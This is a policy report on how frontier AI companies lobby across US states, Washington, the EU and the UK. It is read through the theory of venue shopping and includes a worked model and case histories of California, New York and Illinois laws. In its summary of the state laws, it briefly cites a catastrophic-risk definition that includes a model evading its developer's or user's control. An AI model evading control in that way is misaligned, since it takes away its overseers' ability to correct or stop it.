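# How AI Developers Lobby in Different Jurisdictions, and What Research on Venue Shopping Predicts

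## The companies, the governments and the rules at stake

The few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier developers, lobby several governments at once about the rules that will bind them. A company that loses a dispute over a rule in one place can often reopen it elsewhere, such as in Washington after losing in a state capital, or in a technical committee after losing in a parliament. Political scientists call this venue shopping, which means trying to have an issue decided by whichever institution with authority over it (the venue) is most likely to favor you.

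### One model, many governments

The frontier developers most relevant to this report are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded to build Grok. All five have American owners, although DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Microsoft and Amazon also lobby, as investors, cloud suppliers and developers. France's Mistral is the best-known European developer.

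A developer typically trains a model once, usually in American data centres, and then sells access to it over the internet in most of the world. Governments can claim authority at either end. The EU's AI Act covers any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider has its seat. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the current text of New York's frontier law, reaches any frontier model that someone develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. Moving a head office from San Francisco to Texas therefore changes nothing about a company's duties in New York or Brussels. Only withholding the product does, and that is expensive: the lawmakers behind Illinois's AI law estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), a reporter for Capitol News Illinois. (The estimate is the lawmakers' own,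 and they had an interest in a large number.)

The developer's home government has a different power. It can use export controls to restrict what customers in other countries may buy. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

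### The venues

In the United States, Congress could settle most of these questions by statute and could override state laws on the same subject through preemption. It has passed no law on frontier models, but three states had done so by October 2026, as the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, sets out in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Each state contains several venues. The legislature passes the bill, the governor can veto it or bargain over it, an agency receives the companies' reports, and the attorney general decides whether to sue. The governor can have a lot of influence over a bill. In New York, Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 only after the legislature had agreed to amendments that brought it into line with California's law, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency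 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cities are mostly closed as venues. California's law overrides local ordinances on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and the Illinois bill reserves the subject to the state.

The White House acts by executive order. An order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which makes the federal courts a venue too. Another, in June 2026, set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to models before release. The framework that followed in August provides for testing models' hacking ability, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House had still not published it in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026), so outsiders could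 not judge what the companies had agreed to.

The testing body is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by the middle of 2026 had agreements to evaluate models before release with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. That month *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer that negotiates with the centre may therefore in practice be negotiating with the president's staff. ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped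 publishing its research.

In the European Union, the European Commission proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, amend and adopt them. Companies therefore lobby in Paris and Berlin as well as in Brussels. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models. An amending law that the Council approved in June 2026 clarified the office's powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and left some fields, including law enforcement, border management and financial institutions, to national authorities, as EUbusiness reports in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write technical standards for the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, and once the Commission has accepted a standard, a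 company that follows it is legally presumed to comply. Their committees, which include companies' own engineers, can therefore settle much of what a vague phrase in the law means.

In the United Kingdom, ministers mainly decide the rules on AI, because a government with a majority controls most of what Parliament debates. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology leads on AI, and the Treasury has a strong interest in investment. Existing regulators apply existing law, with the Information Commissioner's Office covering personal data, Ofcom covering online safety, and the Competition and Markets Authority covering market power. The AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the science department. It tests frontier models and publishes research, but it cannot stop a release or require a developer to provide a model.

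### What the rules require in December 2026

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their wording. All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by moving more of the training to after the initial run. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together have more than $500 million in annual revenue. All three address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, and in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's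 control.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets two layers of duties. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, notify the state of critical safety incidents, and refrain from materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also write, publish and comply with a safety framework, which covers how they identify dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they apply, how they protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and how they manage risks from using the model internally. The statute leaves the content of the framework largely to the company, so a company can be penalized much more easily for breaking its framework than for writing a weak one. None of the three laws fixes a level of risk at which a developer has to stop.

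The states differ beyond this common core. California's SB 53 is the only one of the three laws in force, and most of it has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). It protects employees who report dangers, which New York's amended act does not. New York adds a permanent office inside its Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers. These developers may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. A privately held company's statement must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. From 2028 the office will also recommend changes to the law every year, giving the companies a regular chance to argue for amendments.

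Illinois goes furthest of the three states. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it is the only one that will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars any financial interest between auditor and developer and gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act and whether its internal controls work. This is a narrower job than testing the model for dangerous abilities, and the two kinds of third-party assessment are easy to confuse in the lobbying record.

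New York and Illinois also let a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter. The Illinois bill accepts a federal substitute only if, like the bill, it requires independent audits.

California has since added a voluntary scheme. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January, sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI systems (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). A companion law creates a register of AI auditors. OpenAI called the laws a step in the right direction and said it would prefer a federal requirement, the trade publication CIO Dive reported. Two members of Congress, one from each party, have circulated a discussion draft of the "Great American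 AI Act", which would make large developers hire federally licensed auditors (DLA Piper, 2026).

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the American rules do. Its basic duties, among them technical documentation and a copyright policy, start at about 10^23 training operations. Above 10^25, or if the Commission designates a smaller model, the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. CSIS, using public estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above the American threshold of 10^26 in May 2026 and about fifteen more above the EU's 10^25. Both counts are probably low, since developers rarely publish their training compute. The EU's list of harms is also longer and includes large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

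The Act states those four duties in broad terms. The detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document through which a provider can show that it complies. A provider that does not sign has to prove compliance some other way. The Code's safety chapter calls for outside evaluation of a model unless the model resembles one already accepted as safe or the provider cannot find qualified evaluators.

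The United Kingdom has no comparable statute. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but that year's King's Speech, in which the government announces its bills, softened this to a commitment to seek appropriate legislation. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). Developers give the AI Security Institute access to their models voluntarily.

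| Rule | Status, December 2026 | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside assessment | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days | Optional; the company discloses its extent | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Optional; the company discloses its extent | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | 72 hours | Yearly audit of compliance | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
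| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, by severity | Expected under the Code, with exceptions | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| United Kingdom | No statute on frontier models | None | Voluntary testing | None |

All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The size of the fines partly explains why companies fight some rules harder than others. California's maximum fine is $1 million, according to BillTrack50's summary of the bill, which is trivial for any company large enough to owe it. A fine of 3% of turnover would be more than $12 billion for Google's parent Alphabet, whose revenue passed $400 billion in 2025.

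### Lobbying, and what the registers show

Lobbying is communicating with officials to influence a law, regulation or other government decision. Companies lobby through their own staff, hired firms and trade associations, which represent companies in an industry. Examples include TechNet in the United States, DigitalEurope in Brussels and techUK in London. An association can oppose a bill that some of its members would rather not oppose under their own names. American companies can also give to a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. Super PACs report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but a donor may be a non-profit that keeps its funders private. Britain caps what outside groups may spend in the run-up to a general election.

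The US federal lobbying register has the most useful data on spending. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies and lobbying firms file quarterly reports with their spending to the nearest $10,000, the bills and issues they worked on, the names of their lobbyists, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. The reports omit which officials the lobbyists met, how much was spent on each bill and, most problematically for research on venue shopping, which side the company took. Companies and firms need not list staff who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying. The spending totals usually exclude advertising aimed at the public.

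Each state has its own lobbying register and forms, so researchers have to add up a company's American total by hand. California's quarterly filings give spending and bill numbers but not the company's position on each bill. Other legislative records can fill that gap. California's committee analyses list a bill's supporters and opponents, and in Illinois anyone can file a witness slip for or against a bill.

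The EU's Transparency Register covers the Commission, the Parliament and the Council. Lobbyists in effect have to register before they can meet a commissioner or a senior official. Registrants themselves declare their estimated yearly lobbying costs in broad bands, the staff involved, the legislative files they follow and the associations they have joined. The Commission and members of the Parliament also publish lists of meetings. The register is weakest on the Council, because a company can lobby on an EU law by persuading a ministry in Paris or Berlin, and the register will not show it.

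Britain's lobbying register provides the least information. It covers only consultant lobbyists, which are firms that contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of clients, and it lists those clients but no spending figures. A developer's own employees do not have to register, so most of OpenAI's or Google's lobbying of the British government is recorded, if at all, as a line in a department's quarterly list of ministers' meetings.

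## Venue shopping: definition, model and evidence

Lobbying registers give some idea of where companies lobby, but not why they chose one institution over another. Political scientists usually explain that choice as venue shopping, an idea from Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), a book about why American policies often stay the same for decades and then change within a few years.

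Baumgartner and Jones start from the premise that attention is limited. Senior officials cannot consider every issue at once, so they leave most of them to small groups of specialists, typically civil servants and the interest groups they deal with regularly. Such a group may hold what Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly. Paul Cairney's textbook chapter *Punctuated Equilibrium* (2011) explains that the monopoly rests on an institution that limits who takes part and on a widely accepted way of seeing the problem, called the policy image. An issue that looks technical or dull attracts few outsiders, so the specialists can keep settling it among themselves.

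People shut out by the monopoly usually begin by arguing with the officials in charge. If that fails, they can take the issue to another institution with authority over it, such as a different congressional committee, a court or another level of government. The new institution brings in people who see the problem differently, and the new image gives other institutions a reason to get involved. Baumgartner and Jones found that this process had broken up or transformed the American policy communities for tobacco, pesticides, trucking and nuclear power, among others.

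Venue shopping means taking an issue to a friendlier institution, and it can take two forms. A company can try to move the decision itself, for example by persuading Congress to take over a subject that the states have been regulating. It can also leave the decision where it is and direct its lobbying at whichever of the institutions involved is most sympathetic. Marshall and Bernhagen (2017), in *Government-business relations in multi-level systems*, point out that lobbyists in the EU mostly do the second, because several institutions share in each decision and a lobbyist cannot remove any of them from the process.

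Venue shopping can also be defensive. In *The Mouse That Roared*, a case study of the campaign to restrict garden pesticides in Canadian towns, Pralle (2006) found that groups try to keep issues out of venues they dislike as well as move them into venues they prefer. Pralle also warned that the tactic sometimes backfires.

### Forum shopping, regulatory arbitrage and exit threats

Forum shopping is the same practice among courts, treaties and international organisations. *Tribunal Specialization and Institutional Targeting in Patent Enforcement*, for example, examines patent owners' choice between suing in a specialist tribunal and suing in an ordinary court. Many scholars use "venue" and "forum" interchangeably, which usually does no harm, but some campaigns involve both practices. *Boomerangs over Lac Léman* (Eckhardt and De Bièvre, 2015) uses interviews to reconstruct one such campaign,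 by European shoe importers. In 2006 the EU put anti-dumping duties on Chinese shoes, meaning extra tariffs on goods that it judged unfairly cheap, and in 2009 it extended them. After lobbying unsuccessfully in Brussels and the national capitals, the importers joined their Chinese suppliers in persuading the Chinese government to challenge the duties at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where only governments can bring cases. Turning from Brussels to Beijing was venue shopping, since the Chinese government had the authority to decide whether to file, while having the WTO judge whether the duties were lawful was forum shopping.

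Regulatory arbitrage means moving or relabelling an activity so that a looser rule applies to it, without changing any rule. American online betting companies did this in the 1990s by setting up in Antigua, which let them take bets without paying corporate tax. American prosecutors pursued the owners anyway, and around 2001 the federal government and several states tightened their laws on online sports betting. The companies then persuaded Antigua to bring a WTO case against the American laws. This was venue shopping, because they wanted to change the rule they had earlier tried to escape.

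An exit threat is a stated or implied warning that a company will withhold products or investment if a government adopts a rule. Kim and Milner, in *Multinational Corporations and their Influence Through Lobbying on Foreign Policy*, treat promises of new investment and threats to withdraw it as bargaining tools that multinationals use when lobbying. An exit threat and venue shopping can occur in the same meeting. Suppose a company fails to stop a bill in a state legislature, then tells the governor it will build its next data centre elsewhere unless the governor vetoes the bill. Going to the governor is venue shopping, and the warning about the data centre is an exit threat. The company could have made the same threat to the legislators, and such a threat could work even in a country with only one institution to lobby.

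The other practices also overlap with one another. Some multinationals set up a subsidiary in a country whose investment treaty with a third government lets investors take that government to arbitration. The company relocates something, as in arbitrage, but it does so to reach a tribunal, so this is better described as forum shopping. Exit threats are easier to distinguish from arbitrage, because a threat has succeeded if the company stays where it is, while arbitrage requires it to move.

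### A model of the choice

The basic theory treats lobbying in a venue as an investment, whose expected gain is the chance of winning times the value of winning, minus the cost. Suppose blocking a new duty, such as a yearly audit, is worth 100 units to a company. Lobbying the state legislature to defeat the bill costs 10 and has a 0.3 chance of success. Lobbying Congress to override the state law costs 20 and has a 0.5 chance. Suppose also that either win is enough and, for now, that the two outcomes are independent.

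The state venue alone is worth 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20, and the federal venue alone is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30. If the company lobbies in both, it fails only if it loses in both, with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Its chance of success is then 0.65, so lobbying in both is worth 65 − 30 = 35. Now suppose an election cuts the chance of success in the federal venue to 0.1.

| Strategy | Chance of blocking, federal chance 0.5 | Expected gain | Chance of blocking, federal chance 0.1 | Expected gain |
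|---|---|---|---|---|
| State only | 0.30 | 20 | 0.30 | 20 |
| Federal only | 0.50 | 30 | 0.10 | −10 |
| Both | 0.65 | 35 | 0.37 | 7 |

After the election, the company does best by lobbying only the state. With the other numbers unchanged, lobbying only the state is best when the federal chance is below about 0.29, lobbying both venues is best between about 0.29 and 0.67, and lobbying only Congress is best above that. The company's interests are the same throughout, even though it might publicly praise federal leadership one year and state leadership the next.

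In the model, a company's budget also limits which venues it can lobby. A company that can spend only 20 has to choose Congress alone and give up the extra 5, and one that can spend only 10 can lobby only the state. An additional venue is most useful when the first is likely to fail. For a company already lobbying Congress, the state campaign adds 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 15 at a cost of 10.

These results depend on strong assumptions. If the same thing decides both outcomes, such as a public scandal about the industry, lobbying in the second venue adds little to the company's chance of winning. In the extreme case, where the company never wins in the state without also winning in Congress, lobbying both gives a 0.5 chance of winning at a cost of 30. The expected net payoff is 20, less than the 30 from lobbying Congress alone.

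The assumption that either win suffices is even more important. It fits a rule that has to pass several stages, because its opponents need to stop it only once. But if two states can each impose the duty, and either state's law would in practice bind the company everywhere, the company must win in both. With chances of 0.3 and 0.5, its probability of doing so is 0.15, so it would spend 30 for an expected benefit of 15. A company in this position has a strong reason to seek a venue that can settle the question for every state at once. The model also assumes that a loss costs only the money spent, but a campaign that backfires can leave the company with a stricter rule than the one it tried to block.

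### Habit, identity and learning

Pralle (2003) had earlier raised the more basic objection that groups often do not choose this way. In *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, Pralle studied environmental campaigners who took their fight over Canada's forests abroad, and accepted the general theory but found the practice messier than most studies had suggested. Groups experimented, sometimes without much calculation. They kept to certain venues because those suited how they saw themselves as organisations, or because they already knew the officials there. They also changed venue when their understanding of the problem changed.

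The model can account for some of this. Knowing the officials makes lobbying cheaper, so the model can treat habit as a lower cost. For example, many staff at lobbying firms used to work in Congress, and American disclosure filings show that firms lobbying for clients are over 20 percentage points more likely to lobby Congress alone than organisations that lobby for themselves. Identity is harder to fit into the model. Varone, Gava and colleagues (2018), in *Interest Groups as Multi-Venue Players*, argue that citizen groups have to show their members that they are fighting in every venue, so they have a reason to enter venues even where they expect to lose. Companies do not have members, although they may care how employees or customers see them.

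The main difficulty in testing the theory is telling venue shopping apart from learning. A company that used to oppose all regulation and now asks for a federal law may be shopping for a weak law, or it may have changed its mind about the risk. It would choose the same venue in both cases, so its response when that venue starts to move towards a strict rule is more informative.

### The evidence on where groups lobby

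The largest test uses American federal filings from 2008 to 2016. Each of its roughly 1.1 million records covers one organisation lobbying for one client on one issue in one quarter. The organisation lobbied Congress in 76% of the records, the executive branch in 40%, and both in only 16%. The number of lobbyists on the issue, a measure of resources, is by far the strongest predictor of whether an organisation lobbies both. When the logarithm of that number is two standard deviations higher, the probability of lobbying both branches is more than 30 percentage points higher.

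Political sympathy has a much smaller effect. When a group's views move two standard deviations closer to the president's relative to Congress's, the probability that it lobbies only Congress falls by 5.5 points, and the probability that it lobbies only the executive rises by 3.4. When different parties control the two chambers, which makes Congress less likely to pass anything, the probability of lobbying only Congress falls by 2.3 points.

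There are reasons for caution about all of these numbers. A group that has already decided to lobby both branches will need more lobbyists, so that decision may explain some of the apparent effect of resources. For about three quarters of the records, the measure of a group's views is an average for its type of organisation, which hides disagreements between companies in the same industry. In the statistical model, lobbying one branch strongly predicts not lobbying the other. This is partly because the sample contains only groups that lobbied at least one of the two, so any group that did not lobby Congress must have lobbied the executive. The filings do not cover state governments or the courts.

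Marshall and Bernhagen's study of national and EU lobbying is much smaller, but it uses companies' own accounts of their relations with governments. In 2015 and 2016 they surveyed 56 of the largest German and British companies, asking how they divided their lobbying time and how they rated their relations with public authorities on a five-point scale from very cooperative to very conflictual. For each step towards conflict at home, the EU's share of the time companies spent lobbying either the EU or their own government was 8.3 percentage points higher. German companies lobbied the EU more when relations at home were bad, while British companies did so only when relations with the EU were better than relations at home. Other things equal, the EU's share was about 21 percentage points smaller for British companies than for German ones.

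Since the study questioned 56 companies only once, it can show that companies in conflict at home lobby Brussels more, but not that any company shifted because relations had worsened. Ehrlich and Jones (2017) reached a compatible result in *Whom do European corporations lobby?*, using other data on individual companies. Companies from countries where lobbying at home was more costly or less rewarding were more likely to lobby the EU.

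The same pattern appears below the national level. Holyoke, Brown and Henig (2012), in *Shopping in the Political Arena*, surveyed advocates in three American states on charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. Advocates who made no progress at the state level tended to turn to local officials, including some who had not previously dealt with the issue. They preferred lawmakers who shared their views, but most also went wherever officials were already working on the issue, sympathetic or not. Limited resources restricted how many venues they could lobby. The model is compatible with advocates going where officials are active, since lobbying wastes money where no decision is near.

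Surveys depend on what groups report about themselves, but Varone and colleagues used official records to trace 1,088 groups through six disputes. Three were in California and three in Switzerland, with one in each place on stem-cell research, railways and renewable energy. Only 20% of the groups in California were active in more than one venue, against 42% in Switzerland, where the stages of making a law are more closely connected and groups tend to follow an issue through all of them. Citizen groups were slightly more likely than business groups to be active in several venues (32% against 29%), and the difference remained in the statistical analysis. Groups that had lost at their first attempt were also more likely to appear in another venue, although the researchers had data on earlier defeats for only three quarters of the groups.

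Eckhardt and De Bièvre studied companies that lobby foreign governments. They reviewed ten years of WTO disputes and interviewed trade experts to find cases in which companies had prompted a foreign government to act against their home government. They found four likely examples and studied two in detail, the disputes over Chinese shoes and Antiguan betting. In both, the home government had refused to help the companies, which were few and rich enough to organise and pay for a long legal fight. The companies also had something to offer the foreign government. Betting employed over 4,000 people in Antigua, out of a population of about 80,000, and the betting companies agreed to pay the legal costs. Because the researchers looked for cases of this kind, their study shows how such lobbying works but not how common it is.

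The outcomes were mixed. The EU let its shoe duties lapse in April 2011, as the importers wanted, but the WTO case may not have been the reason, because the panel rejected most of China's claims. The betting companies found a favorable venue in the WTO, where Antigua won against the United States in 2004, but the WTO had no power to change American law and the United States did not comply. In 2013 the WTO allowed Antigua to retaliate by suspending American intellectual property rights. By then the number of online betting companies on the island had fallen, from over 100 in 2000 to 30 in 2007.

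### Six predictions

Applied to companies, the theory and the evidence yield six predictions, some much better supported than others.

1. Companies move issues to friendlier venues. This is well supported as a claim about effort, since the federal filings, the European company data and the charter-school survey all point the same way, although the effect of political sympathy in the filings is modest. There is much less evidence that companies succeed in moving the decision itself, and most of it comes from case studies. A survey of 243 companies in regulated industries, such as energy and telecommunications, across 29 European countries even found that they mostly concentrate on whichever level of government holds the legal power. They approached several regulators mainly when the issue was prominent, technical and important to them.

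2. A company's preferred venue flips when politics change. The support is only partial. The model predicts abrupt switches, while the American filings show shifts of a few percentage points, and one president was in office for all but the first of the nine years they cover. Habit would also slow any switch. There is an innocent explanation for some preferences, too, because a company that sells nationwide may want a single national rule whichever party is in power. The telling case is a company that stops asking for a federal law once Congress looks likely to pass a strict one.

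3. Companies vary their arguments by audience while their interests stay fixed. There are good reasons to expect this but few direct tests. Cirone (2011), in *Interests in the Supranational*, explains that the European Commission needs technical expertise to draft laws, whereas members of the European Parliament, who face voters, want to know how much support a policy has. A lobbyist would sensibly offer each of them something different. The shoe importers' goal was always to end the duties, but in Beijing the persuasive point was that a WTO case could help Chinese exports. Most of the research counts who lobbies where and does not examine what they argue. Testing the prediction properly means comparing one company's statements to several audiences at about the same time, since a change over several years could reflect learning.

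4. Rich actors work many venues at once. The American filings support this strongly. Kim and Milner add that American companies raise their lobbying spending when they become multinational, compared with similar companies that remain domestic, and that multinationals lobby on a wider range of foreign-policy issues. The Californian and Swiss evidence looks contradictory, but it compares business groups with citizen groups and does not compare large budgets with small ones. Wide coverage also does not guarantee success. Varone, Ingold and Jourdain, in *Defending the status quo across venues and coalitions*, found that a central place in the network of groups lobbying on California's stem-cell rules was not enough to make defenders of the existing rules more successful.

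5. Opponents shop too. This is well supported, and it is where the theory began, with outsiders challenging a monopoly. Buffardi, Pekkanen and Smith (2015), in *Shopping or Specialization?*, found that American non-profits lobby both the executive and the legislature, even though most do not consider themselves advocacy groups. In California's renewable-energy dispute, the utility PG&E lobbied the legislature and the regulator and spent $13.9 million against a ballot measure, while the consumer group TURN opposed the utilities before the legislature, the governor's office and the regulator. The opponents' weakness is stamina. Pakull, Marshall and Bernhagen (2020), in *Shop till you drop?*, surveyed 734 European interest groups and concluded that non-business groups use up much of their limited resources while the Commission is drafting a law. Business groups still have resources left when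 regulatory agencies work out the details.

6. Losers reopen settlements elsewhere. The support is good in systems where one institution can overturn another's decision. Jourdain, Hug and Varone (2017), in *Lobbying across venues*, followed lobbying on four Californian policies and found that groups that had failed in one venue were more likely than winners to mobilise when the issue moved to another. Opponents challenged about 69% of California's ballot initiatives in the 1970s and 1990s, and had 38% of those that voters adopted struck down at least in part. For companies the prediction is less secure, since Jourdain and colleagues also found business groups less likely than public interest groups to mobilise across venues. If it holds for companies, those that lose over a statute should reappear when officials write the detailed rules, when someone challenges the law in court, and when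 the legislature next considers amendments.

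## Moving decisions between the states and Washington

The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws is the clearest case of AI companies trying to move a decision between levels of government. One act of Congress could spare a company from fighting the same requirement in each state. When Congress is deadlocked, the company can try to get the large states to pass laws it can accept. OpenAI has tried both since 2023, and its rivals have not always shared its goals.

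### Federal licensing and California's SB 1047

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged a Senate subcommittee to create a federal agency that would license the most capable models and could take a licence away from a developer that broke safety standards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the same subcommittee in July that developers should have to get new models tested and audited. Google preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, each in its own field. A licensing rule would have been hardest on Meta, which lets anyone download its Llama models, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, argued publicly against regulating AI research. Elon Musk, who founded xAI that summer, called for a federal "referee". Congress did not act on these proposals. No state was close to passing a law on frontier models, so nobody was turning to Washington to avoid one.

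In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe. OpenAI opposed it and argued that the federal government should handle frontier safety. Google registered as "oppose unless amended". Meta opposed the bill too, although its registered position was only "concerns". Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it was not certain. Musk endorsed the bill. Newsom vetoed it that September.

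OpenAI's argument was consistent with what Altman had told the Senate. But Congress was not close to passing a comparable bill, so leaving the matter to Congress in practice meant having no rule. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the safety group Encode, blames the veto partly on OpenAI's lobbyists. Newsom's spokesperson told Politico that no single stakeholder engineers the governor's decisions on AI.

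### The 2025 campaign for preemption

After the 2024 elections gave Republicans control of the White House and both chambers of Congress, Washington became a friendlier venue for companies that wanted light rules. In February 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI strategy, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sent theirs in March. OpenAI proposed that the federal government exempt developers from state laws on frontier models if they worked voluntarily with a federal testing body. Google asked for preemption of state laws alongside a light federal framework, and Meta also supported preemption. In its submission, Anthropic focused on export controls and federal testing of models for security risks, and did not ask for preemption.

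In 2025 OpenAI still wanted the federal government to decide, as it had in 2023, but it asked for a much weaker rule. The agency Altman described to the Senate could have stopped a company from operating, while the 2025 proposal let developers choose whether to participate. Of all OpenAI's moves, this one fits the theory of venue shopping best, because a company that only wanted one national standard would not have needed to make it voluntary.

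In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The moratorium's sponsors used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of the 100 votes. Senate rules limit such bills to provisions that affect the budget, so senators rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and a group of Republican governors objected to the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

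OpenAI, Google and Meta supported a federal moratorium, and Anthropic opposed it. Amodei wrote in the *New York Times* that ten years was too long for a technology changing so quickly. He proposed a national transparency standard instead, which could then override state laws. Anthropic therefore objected to preempting the states before Congress had written its own rule, which the other three companies were willing to accept.

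Supporters of preemption next tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, and failed again. In his executive order of December 2025, President Trump created the task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money. An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself, so the administration still needed a court ruling or an act of Congress. That month, xAI separately sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for legislation that would preempt state AI laws. Build American AI, a non-profit affiliated with a super PAC that OpenAI's president helps to fund, urged Congress to adopt the framework, according to the news site Common Dreams.

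### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The states kept legislating in the meantime. California's SB 53 left out the audits and liability for catastrophes that had made SB 1047 contentious. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it in September 2025. OpenAI lobbied against it, including in a letter to Newsom. Meta waited until the legislature had passed the bill and then called it a step in the right direction.

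In New York, trade associations did much of the lobbying against the RAISE Act. The Computer & Communications Industry Association and Tech:NYC, which both represent Google and Meta, opposed it. Anthropic was less enthusiastic than it had been in California, and its policy chief, Jack Clark, criticised the bill. The legislature's original version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The version that Hochul agreed to sign in December, eight days after Trump's executive order, included neither the ban nor fines that high.

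Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer and a former Democratic strategist, told Politico that the company had been particularly successful with Governors Newsom and Hochul, and called them "incredibly important". Lehane said they worried that an overly strict law would cost their states part of the AI economy. In Calvin's view, OpenAI worked consistently to weaken SB 53, then watered down the RAISE Act by pressing Hochul to align it with California's law. By both accounts, OpenAI found the governor's office a better venue than the legislature.

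### Reverse federalism

By the spring of 2026, OpenAI was calling its state lobbying approach "reverse federalism". Under this approach, large states pass matching laws that become a national standard in practice, and Congress can later write that standard into federal law. Lehane told Politico that California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate anyway and that the open question was "what kind" of regulation they would choose.

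Lehane modelled the plan on the technology industry's campaign on data privacy, in which lobbyists secured nearly identical state laws while Congress failed to pass a federal one. Many privacy advocates saw those laws as a gift to the industry, especially because individuals could not sue over violations. According to Politico, the frontier laws that OpenAI favors similarly impose few new liabilities for catastrophic harm.

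This criticism fits Illinois less well. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, OpenAI first backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3444, whose central provision would have shielded developers from some liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of damage. In May 2026 it endorsed SB 315, which has no such shield and requires yearly audits. Calvin, who had expected OpenAI to lobby for a copy of the California and New York laws without audits, told Politico that the endorsement was a pleasant surprise. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that on the day the Illinois House unanimously passed SB 315, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to match the three states' requirements. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July.

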